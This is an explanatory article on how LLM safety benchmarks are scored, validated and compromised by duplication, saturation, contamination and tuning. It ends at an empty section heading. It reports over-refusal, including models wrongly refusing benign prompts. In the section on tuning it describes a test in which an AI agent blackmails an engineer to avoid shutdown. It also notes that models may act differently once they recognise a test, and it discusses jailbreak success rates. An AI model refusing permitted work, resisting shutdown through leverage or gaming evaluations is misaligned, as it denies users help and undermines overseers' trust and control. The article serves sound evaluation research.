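# Do LLM safety benchmarks reflect how safe models are, and how should a new benchmark be validated against them?

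## What is an LLM safety benchmark, and what can its score mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. The companies that release these models train them to decline certain requests, such as those for malware or help harassing someone. A safety benchmark tests how reliably a model behaves as intended in such cases. It consists of a set of test prompts, a rule for judging the answers, and a way of turning the judgements into a score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on a pass rate, the share of answers that a judge accepts or rejects. Readers commonly treat this rate as a measure of the model's safety, but whether it is one depends on how testers obtain it.

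### From one prompt to a ranking

The designers of a safety benchmark might include this invented prompt under "theft": "My neighbour is away this week. How can I tell from the street whether a house has an alarm?" Someone keeping an eye on the neighbour's house could ask this, but the designers include it because a burglar could too. Most benchmark prompts are more openly harmful. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 alongside an automated method of attacking models, is a list of 520 short harmful instructions. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), many later studies reused AdvBench as a refusal test.

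The tester sends the prompt to the model under fixed settings. These include the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), the temperature (how much randomness enters the answer) and a limit on the answer's length. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this step as R = L(P; φ), where the system L turns the prompt P into a response R under the settings φ. The settings are included because the same model may answer differently with a different system prompt.

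Suppose the model replies that alarm companies often leave a sticker by the front door and a siren box under the eaves. A judge then labels the answer, given the prompt. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", or a second language model following written instructions, and the three could easily disagree on this item. The phrase rule would mark the answer harmful because it finds no refusal. A person might mark it safe because anyone walking past the house can see a sticker. A model judge's label would depend on its instructions, which differ between benchmarks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 5,694 prompts covering 314 risk categories, which come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Its model judge gives 0 to an answer that helps with the risky activity, even if the answer carries an ethical warning, 0.5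 to an evasive answer and 1 to a refusal, so the reply about stickers would probably get 0.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge, J, from s, the verdict that an ideal adjudicator would reach under a precise definition of harm. Testers normally have only J but want to make claims about s.

With a label for every prompt, the tester counts. The safety score is the share of test prompts on which the judge labels the answer safe, so higher is safer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts on which the judge labels the answer harmful, so lower is safer. A formal version comes from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a collection of 510 harmful behaviours, from cybercrime to copyright violation, with a standard procedure for running attacks on models. For a behaviour y, an attack method g and a model f,

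ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where x₁ to x_N are the test prompts that the attack method generates, and the classifier c returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

When every prompt is harmful and the judge has only two labels, the safety score is 1 minus the ASR. With a middle label, the score can differ from 1 minus the ASR. If a model responds to 100 harmful prompts with 70 refusals, 20 evasive answers and 10 harmful ones, its ASR is 0.10. Its mean score is 0.80 if refusals score 1, evasive answers 0.5 and harmful answers 0. Its refusal rate, which Zeng and colleagues report as a model's result, is 0.70.

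Next the tester combines the categories, and here a choice that looks like bookkeeping can reverse a ranking. In this invented example two models answer the same 200 prompts:

| Category | Prompts | Model A, safe answers | Model B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 100 | 90 (0.90) | 80 (0.80) |
| Harassment | 60 | 57 (0.95) | 48 (0.80) |
| Medical advice | 40 | 20 (0.50) | 34 (0.85) |
| All prompts pooled | 200 | 0.835 | 0.810 |
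| Mean of the three categories | | 0.783 | 0.817 |

Model A leads if every prompt counts equally, and Model B leads if every category does. No label has changed. Published rankings contain the same choice. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five existing benchmarks, HarmBench among them, into one score from 0 to 1 by taking the mean over benchmarks. The smallest of the five has 100 prompts and the largest 58,492 questions, and each contributes a fifth of the total. (The software behind the ranking, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.)

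### Why refusing everything earns full marks

Refusal means declining a harmful request, and over-refusal means wrongly declining a harmless one. A test with only harmful prompts cannot detect over-refusal, so a program that replied "I cannot help with that" to every message would get a safety score of 1 and an ASR of 0. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

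Their test suite therefore combines 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones with 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. They sort each answer into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The program that always refuses handles every unsafe prompt correctly and fails on every safe one. A program that always complies does the reverse, and would get a perfect result if the suite had only safe prompts.

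Including both kinds of item helps only if the scoring formula gives credit for both. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records the model catches and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690 without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones.

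### Three readings of one number

Readers may take a score of 0.95 to mean that the model is safer than one that scored 0.90, that it will misbehave in about 5% of conversations, or that an attacker has a 5% chance of getting what they want. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Comparing models is the most modest use of a score, and it is the use that Wang and colleagues examine. A developer choosing a model for a product needs only the order of the candidates. It doesn't matter if both scores are far too high, as long as the order is right and would hold on another reasonable set of prompts. The prompts are still a sample, so careful comparisons include confidence intervals, ranges that show how much a score could vary by chance with the choice of prompts.

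Forecasting how often a model will misbehave in use requires knowing how often people make the kinds of request a benchmark tests, and no benchmark score includes that. Yu and colleagues propose a rough conversion that multiplies the failure rate (1 minus the refusal rate) by the prevalence of that kind of request in real traffic. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, with refusal rates from AIR-Bench categories and prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For self-harm, the refusal rate is 97.8% and about 5 queries in 10,000 concern the subject, which gives roughly 11 failures per million queries. For hate and toxicity, the figures are 95.1% and 14 in 10,000, or roughly 69 failures per million. The estimated failure counts differ about sixfold, although the refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart.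 The conversion assumes that users phrase their requests much as the test prompts do, and it counts failures without weighing how bad each one is.

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, is a separate matter. An attacker can reword a refused request, add text that confuses the model, or try again. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a definite meaning only relative to a threat model, which states what counts as success, what goals the attacker pursues, and the conditions and resources of the attack. For example, if a jailbreak works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Both 5% and 64% are correct attack success rates for the same model, the first for one attempt and the second for 20.

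The three readings can favour different models. One model might decline 99% of plain harmful requests but give way to a known jailbreak 60% of the time, while another declines 95% and gives way 10% of the time. The first is the better choice for a service whose users never attack it, and the second for one whose users do. Which has the higher "safety level" depends on what the level is meant to measure. Yu and colleagues make this point by contrasting safety with temperature, whose scale is anchored by physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Kaiyom and colleagues state that HELM Safety cannot be used to designate a model as safe, because its tests do not cover all risks.

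A benchmark score can be precise without measuring safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines an unsafe answer as one containing the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply that definition without error, but the score would have nothing to do with safety.

### Validity belongs to a use of the score

Researchers on AI evaluation have largely adopted the vocabulary that designers of school and personnel tests settled on long ago. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidelines from three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. It rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. A mathematics test may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course but a poor one for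 evaluating their teachers, and evidence for the first use does not support the second. Similarly, proof that a benchmark ranks models correctly would not show whether its scores predict anything.

A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure. For the burglary item, the construct might be refusal to assist theft. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures its claimed construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) traces it through four links: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the resulting claim about the phenomenon. A benchmark can fail by covering too little of its construct, for instance if all its theft prompts are one-sentence questions in standard English while real offenders write differently. It can also fail by measuring something outside the construct. If a weak model "passes" because it does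 not understand the question well enough to give useful help, the score has partly measured competence.

Since nobody can observe a construct directly, researchers look at how the score relates to other things. Three of these relations have names.

- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Wang and colleagues, for example, treat two benchmarks of resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read) as a convergent pair, which ought to rank models alike.
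- Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with measures of different constructs. The same study uses success on ordinary customer-service tasks for this purpose, because a safety score that merely tracked task success would be redundant.
- Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts an outcome outside the test, such as misbehaviour after release.

To compare many tests at once, researchers compute a matrix of the correlations between each pair of tests, or they fit item response theory models. These statistical models estimate a trait of the test-taker and the difficulty of each item together.

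### Agreement, separation and stability

All of this requires a way to express how far two tests agree about a set of models. The usual tool is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that compares only the orders and ignores the size of the gaps. Suppose two tests give four invented models these safety scores:

| Model | Test 1 | Rank on Test 1 | Test 2 | Rank on Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
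| Elm | 0.98 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Fir | 0.97 | 2 | 0.55 | 3 |
| Oak | 0.96 | 3 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Yew | 0.90 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 |

Kendall's tau compares how two tests order each pair of models. Four models make six pairs. Both tests put Elm above Fir, and both put Elm, Fir and Oak above Yew, so four pairs agree in order. The tests order Elm and Oak differently, and also Fir and Oak, so two pairs disagree. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1. A pair that is tied on either test counts as neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and some versions of the formula correct for this. Spearman's rho, the other common measure, uses the difference between each model's two ranks. Here the differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 6.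 With n models, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares)/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 0.40.

Neither figure means much with so few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and 9 of those give a tau of 0.33 or higher, so a random ranking would do at least this well more than a third of the time. The model panel, the set of models researchers try a benchmark on, therefore matters as much as the coefficient.

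The table also shows how far apart the models' scores are, which rank correlation ignores. Test 1 puts three of the models within two points of each other, while Test 2 spreads all four widely. Separation is a benchmark's ability to tell models apart. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) calls it separability and requires that a benchmark separate models "with high confidence", so that the winner of a pair stays the same when the researchers resample the data. In *Benchmark^2*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate separation from the scores alone. They divide the standard deviation of the models' scores by the mean score, then multiply by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than 0.02. They regard a result under 0.2 as minimal and one over 0.4 as good. Test 1 gets less than 0.03 and Test 2 more than 0.3.

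Qian and colleagues devised the measure for tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and it needs care with safety data. If we express the Test 1 results as attack success rates (0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.10), the spread stays the same but the mean drops from about 0.95 to about 0.05. The separation figure then rises above 0.4, which changes its rating from minimal to good, although the models' answers are the same.

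Stability is how closely scores or rankings match when testers rerun or regenerate the test. Qian and colleagues estimate it by drawing 100 random subsets of a benchmark's items, ranking the models on each subset, and averaging Kendall's tau over all pairs of rankings. They call a result above 0.7 high. A high result rules out only one kind of error. For example, a judge that marks every answer containing the word "sorry" as safe could produce almost the same ranking on every subset, whatever the models wrote after the apology.

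## Do the test prompts represent the harms they stand for?

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of the requests that might lead a model to do harm. Its designers decide which harms to include, how the imagined user asks for help, and how many prompts each harm gets. These choices affect the score, but readers can't identify them from the score alone.

### What 210 benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues found their 210 benchmarks by searching conference proceedings and preprints for papers that paired the word "benchmark" with a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They coded the papers in batches and stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked every coding decision. The search brought in benchmarks for driving systems and medical images as well as chatbots, and this stopping rule does not produce a random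 sample. They call their counts "indicative trends rather than precise measurements", which seems the right way to read the percentages.

They sorted the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. Of the 210, 170 (81%) test only "known knowns", risks that researchers have already documented and whose triggers the designers fix in advance. A typical example is a stored list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of a familiar risk, for instance by varying prompts automatically. Five cover problems that specialists know well but safety testers usually overlook, such as the drop in performance when inputs differ from the training data. Only two are exploratory enough to reveal behaviour that nobody predicted.

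The 81% partly reflects the nature of benchmarks, since nobody can write a prompt for a danger that nobody has imagined, and fixed prompts make models easier to compare. It also depends on how the coders treated attack methods. AdvBench and HarmBench are among the 33, presumably because each came with automated attacks, although their harmful requests are fixed lists. A more damaging finding is that only 72 benchmarks (34%) explicitly list the risks they leave out. Readers of the others can easily mistake a score on a few harms for a measure of overall safety.

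Benchmarks also differ in which harms they concentrate on. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) grouped the prompts of several benchmarks by meaning and found six clusters of harm. Some benchmarks were concentrated in particular clusters, with GretelAI's prompts centred on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm.

Few benchmarks record how bad a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely on a pass rate and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. HarmBench's overall attack success rate, for example, rises as much when a model reproduces a copyrighted text as when it helps with a cyberattack. Just 14 of the 36 benchmarks with severity levels give a principled reason for them, such as an industry standard or a usage policy. The rest depend on the designers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

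### Who writes the prompts, and in what language

Most prompts don't come from the people whose behaviour they imitate. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of text from language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. Very few contained natural conversations between users and models, which matter most for predicting behaviour after release.

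Researchers also reuse each other's prompts, along with any flaws in them. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets drew on older ones; in 2024, 34 of 59 did. One collection in the review comes entirely from the "harmless" half of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers without clear guidelines on what counted as harmless. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited that data and sorted the workers' attempts into ten topics, including an "irrelevant" topic with prompts such as "does time flow forward only, or does it move differently also?" A polite answer to that question provides no evidence about a model's safety.

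Most safety benchmarks are in English only. Röttger and colleagues found this was true of 113 of the 144 datasets (78.5%), and Solanke (2026) counted 165 of the 195 benchmarks (85%) catalogued in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*. The higher figure doesn't prove a trend, because the two collections have different entry rules. However, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages. Even widely used languages other than English received little attention.

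The gap matters because an English score apparently doesn't carry over to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites work in which models gave unsafe answers much more often when a malicious prompt was in a language with little training text. Translating an English benchmark only partly solves this, because the translation keeps the English speaker's choice of subjects and ways of asking. In the SafetyPrompts review, the dataset with the most languages covers 106, and all its test cases are automatic translations. Testers also have to check that the judge works in each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which covered ten languages and five categories of harm, used human annotations of the answers to validate a model judge's labels.

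Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed (143, or 68%) also test only a single exchange, sending the model one message and judging its reply. That format misses some harms. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the paper's authors work. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not react. A single-message test can't include this case, because the dangerous message looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the earlier ones.

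### Alarm words

Many other studies borrow prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) audits both. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data for AI development and so has a commercial interest in finding faults with free datasets. But their counts are easy to check because both prompt lists are public.

Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the combined prompts, after removing common words and instructions such as "write". Overtly criminal language dominated the lists, including "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers hide their purpose, design their requests to get past filters, and use unusual phrasing, whereas these prompts make their harmful purpose obvious. A model could do well by recognising the vocabulary. In another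 experiment, models that had refused nearly all the original prompts complied with most of them after rewording, which suggests that the refusals depended heavily on wording.

The audit compares the prompts with a description of real attacks rather than a sample of them, so its claim that even unskilled offenders "rarely" write this way is untested. Some people surely do type blunt requests. How much the criticism matters also depends on how the two datasets are used. In HarmBench's standard procedure, the listed behaviours are goals, and an attack method turns each goal into the prompts that the model sees, so blunt wording in the list matters little. It matters more when testers send the list to a model unchanged and report the refusals as resistance to attackers.

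### Near-duplicates and the real size of a test

Because repeated phrases suggested that prompts were repeated too, Golchin and Wetter converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings within a dataset, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. They counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. For comparison, they took random samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

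At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-identical partner. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication. At 0.85, 16% of its 200 standard prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of the comparison sample. Keeping one prompt from each group of duplicates at 0.9 reduced AdvBench to 207 prompts and removed none from HarmBench.

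These shares depend on the threshold and on the embedding model. Embedding models rate prompts that begin with the same instruction as similar even when they ask for different things, and the model was chosen to limit this problem. The 11% figure is therefore more open to dispute than the 45% figure, which is based on pairs of prompts that are almost identical.

Duplicates make a test smaller than it looks. Suppose that 520 prompts fall into 104 groups of five, and that each group asks for the same thing in slightly different words. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two prompts from the same group. It is 0 if one result tells nothing about the other, and 1 if the two always match. With n prompts in groups of size m, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average is

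n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.8 the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 124 independent prompts. At ρ = 1 the equivalent number would be 104, one for each group. At ρ = 0.2 it would be 289, because the model would more often refuse one wording and accept another, so each paraphrase would add more information. Paraphrases are therefore worth including, provided that the error bars account for the grouping.

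The difference is large enough to change a conclusion. Suppose two models have attack success rates of 4% and 7%. If all 520 prompts were independent, the three-point gap would be about 2.1 times its standard error, which researchers would usually call significant. With 124 effective prompts it is 1.04 times the standard error, and chance could easily produce it. (Both figures treat the two models' results as independent of each other.)

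Duplicates also give some requests too much weight. A request that appears in twenty versions counts twenty times, which the designers probably never intended. Duplicates can also make a benchmark's rankings look more stable than they are. When researchers check stability by ranking models on random subsets of the benchmark, each subset contains copies of prompts in the others, so the rankings agree more closely than rankings from new prompts would. Duplicates also affect studies that test on a random part of AdvBench to save money, because several of the chosen prompts may come from one group of duplicates.

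### How common each harm is

Even a list without duplicates gives each harm a weight, and few designers derive that weight from how often the harm comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest correcting for this after the test with the conversion behind the self-harm and hate estimates in the previous section:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The table adds two categories to those estimates for Claude 3 Haiku:

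| Category | Refusal rate | Queries per 10,000 | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 5 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 14 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 79 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 593 | 11,500 |

(The main text of the paper prints the refusal rates and results for the last two categories in each other's rows. Its appendix has them the right way round.)

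The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about four percentage points, but the estimated failures differ by nearly a factor of ten, and sexual content accounts for 90% of the total. Yu and colleagues note that the conversion preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the order can change when categories are added together. In the paper's appendix, Claude 3 Opus refuses more than Llama 3 8B on average over the four categories (85.1% against 82.9%), but Llama refuses more of the sexual requests (80.2% against 68.8%). Adding the estimated failures for all four categories gives about 20,000 per million queries for Opus and 13,700 for Llama.

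The weights depend on the service, however, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 random conversations with Ash, and 6 of them (1%) contained signs of suicide risk or self-harm. That share is 20 times WildChat's, though it counts conversations instead of queries. A model with Haiku's 2.2% failure rate would fail about 220 times per million conversations on Ash, compared with 11 times per million queries on WildChat.

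Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark that goes further in accounting for exposure. They tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, and multiplied the shortfalls by the severity of each scenario and the estimated number of teenagers using each product. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude fell below the standard for good care equally often, 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for ChatGPT, mainly because its estimated share of use was 59%, compared with 3% for Claude. This figure can help a public-health agency decide where to look first, but it would be a misleading comparison of the models' safety because it rises with a product's popularity.

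### Rare harms and narrow claims

Frequency alone is a poor guide to what deserves testing. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts that followed WildChat's proportions for the four categories above would have about 858 prompts on sexual content and 7 on self-harm. A model that refused only 80% of self-harm requests would have about a one-in-five chance of refusing all seven. Requests for help with a biological weapon might not appear at all, although one successful request could do more harm than all the other failures in the test. It is better to write many prompts for rare harms, so that the failure rate for each can be measured precisely, and to apply any weights when combining the results.

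Yu and colleagues accept that rare catastrophic harms may matter more than frequent mild ones, and their fuller formula multiplies the failure rate by both prevalence and severity. In their copyright example, they use HarmBench's 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo on copyright requests under known jailbreaks. They assume that 1% of queries are of this kind and that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment. For a platform with 3.65 million queries a year and a typical court award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. With an award of $2.9 million, near the top of the range in American cases, it is about $1.3 million. Halving the failure rate would only halve either sum. The estimate is rough by design, since nobody knows what share of jailbreak attempts concern copyright, but it shows that a failure rate determines little about harm until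 someone estimates the cost of a failure.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and concluded that benchmark scores remain useful evidence if readers attend to what they measure and how. A high refusal rate on AdvBench, for example, supports the claim that a model declines blunt, single-message requests in English for a fairly small set of crimes, but not a claim about how it handles skilled attackers. Failure on AdvBench is more informative than success, since a model that complies with openly criminal requests is unlikely to resist disguised ones.

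A narrow scope also lets people with direct experience of the harm check the prompts. For *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, a practitioner from an accredited children's advocacy centre judged whether each scenario in the relevant categories was harmful and whether an offender or a child at risk might plausibly write it. The designers revised the prompts that failed. This kind of review can remove unrealistic prompts, but it can't establish how often children or offenders write the ones that remain.

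## What happens when the same prompts are reused?

Researchers and developers run the same public prompts on successive generations of models, and the scores can become less informative through saturation, contamination or tuning to the test. A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models score near the maximum, so the score no longer separates them. It is contaminated when a model's training data contains the test prompts or close copies of them. Developers tune to the test when they train or select models for a high score on a particular benchmark. Saturation may simply reflect better models, but contamination and tuning can raise a score with little or no gain in safety.

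### Saturation

Suppose a benchmark has 400 harmful prompts and every model in a comparison scores between 97% and 99%. The worst model gave 12 unsafe answers and the best gave 4, so no two models differ by more than eight answers. If the best and worst models were equally safe, chance would still split their 16 failures at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 7% of the time. For a pair with 8 and 4 failures, the figure is about 38%. Judging errors add more uncertainty, because a judge that mislabels 1% of answers makes about four mistakes per model, which equals the difference between scoring 98% and 99%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 2,300 independent prompts. Yet the worst model failed three times as often as the best, which could matter a great deal in use.

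For safety prompts, the best evidence of saturation comes from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. In OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), four models scored between 0.99 and 1 on the standard set of disallowed requests, while a harder set showed a substantial gap between GPT-4o and the newer o1 models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the standard set "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety, and that OpenAI moved to a harder set of longer conversations that resemble real traffic. OpenAI also retired two prompt injection tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because recent models had saturated them.

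Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its own single-message tests in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and tried to make them harder. Its researchers automatically generated 140,000 prompts, 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign for each of 14 policy areas, compared with 6,000 handwritten prompts in the standard tests. They made the intent of the harmful requests less explicit and added elaborate justifications to the benign ones. The four models tested still handled 98.4% to 99.3% of the harmful requests safely. Opus 4.5's lead of 0.1 percentage points over Opus 4.6 was statistically significant because there were so many prompts, but when Anthropic read the answers more closely, it found no meaningful difference in safety between the two.

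The benign prompts gave a very different result. These are the shares of English prompts that each model wrongly refused:

| Model | Handwritten benign prompts | Harder benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |

The order reversed. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long explanation as a sign of manipulation, and the short handwritten prompts could not reveal this weakness. They also covered explosives, which the harder set left out and which Opus 4.6 approached with extra caution. This difference in topics may explain the improvement in Opus 4.6, but not the jump in Sonnet 4.5.

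Ulurmak and Kurban define saturation as a loss of range among the models of interest, whatever their raw scores, so it depends on the models compared as well as on the prompts. They cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, not specifically safety ones, that rated 29 as highly saturated. Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often than those under two years old (54.5% against 42.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant, so age alone is a weak reason to discard a test.

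### Contamination

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test items enter training data. Developers who collect web text may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the items. Datasets for later training stages may contain similar questions and answers. Some developers may include the items on purpose. Removing exact copies can still leave paraphrases in the data.

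The evidence that contamination inflates scores comes from capability tests. Ulurmak and Kurban describe GSM1K, a set of new school math problems that Scale AI matched to the older GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, did noticeably worse on the new problems, while some leading models did about equally well on both sets. Models that showed more statistical signs of familiarity with the old problems tended to have larger drops in score.

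Researchers can only infer a similar effect for safety prompts, and the comparison with mathematics is imperfect. A model can memorise the answer to a mathematics problem, but the right response to a plainly harmful request is usually to refuse, which a model can do without having seen the request before. Exposure would raise a safety score if the training data paired the prompt with a refusal, or if the model learned to recognise the prompt as a test and behaved differently as a result. Exposure could lower the score if the data paired the prompt with a harmful answer, as a published jailbreak transcript might. Models began to comply when Golchin and Wetter reworded AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, and possible causes include contamination and the models' reliance on alarming words.

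It is also hard to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark's prompts. Some methods look for text to which a model assigns suspiciously high probability, but they work less well on paraphrases, and the makers of closed models rarely let outsiders search their training data. A clean result also applies only until developers collect new web text for training. For a more direct test, researchers could follow the GSM1K design by writing new harmful requests that match AdvBench in topic, length and bluntness, then comparing models trained before and after AdvBench's release in 2023. If only the later models did worse on the new requests than on AdvBench, the cause would probably be exposure or tuning.

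### Tuning to the test

Developers can tune to a benchmark without training on its prompts, either by training on similar prompts or by comparing many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of how tuning can change a safety score. They studied a test used at Anthropic in which a model acts as an AI agent that could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about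 1%.

After training on look-alike scenarios, the problem almost disappeared on this test, but misbehaviour on separate automated audits did not fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked better. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of look-alike scenarios, and the model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's general audit.

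This experiment concerns the conduct of AI agents, so applying its lesson to refusal benchmarks is an inference. Tuning isn't always a fault. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one known jailbreak. If a benchmark is meant only to measure resistance to that jailbreak, such training fixes the problem it measures. The score becomes misleading when readers take it as evidence about a much wider range of behaviour.

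A developer can check whether a model has been tuned to a test by keeping some sources of the test prompts out of training. OpenAI used attacker models to write the fixed jailbreak prompts for testing GPT-6 Astra, and half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker that had not contributed to the training data. A lower refusal rate on that half than on the other would suggest that the model had learned to resist particular attacks rather than jailbreaks in general.

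### Hidden prompt sets

AILuminate, a benchmark run by the non-profit association MLCommons, uses secrecy to guard against both contamination and tuning. Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts from paid suppliers in 12 hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons split them at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. It publishes a tenth of the practice set, provides the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. MLCommons does not disclose which models make up the judge, because a developer who had the judge could use it as a filter and get a perfect score.

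Prompts are assigned at random to the practice set or the official set, so a model that nobody has tuned should do about equally well on both. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 0.5% of the practice prompts (60 answers) and 1.0% of the official ones (120). That gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, which would be strong evidence of tuning to the practice set. But the comparison would not detect tuning to the style that the two sets share. The same suppliers wrote both sets with the same two kinds of user in mind, so training on thousands of similar prompts would raise both scores. MLCommons relies on rules to prevent this. For example, developers may not analyse the hazard topics and tune a system to refuse them selectively, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban.

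Hidden prompt sets are harder for outsiders to check. Golchin and Wetter could count the duplicates in AdvBench because anyone can download it, but nobody outside MLCommons and its partners can do the same for the official AILuminate prompts. Hidden prompts also don't stay fully secret, because testers have to send them to the developer's servers to test a model that runs only there. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways their benchmark could fail.

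### Regenerated prompts

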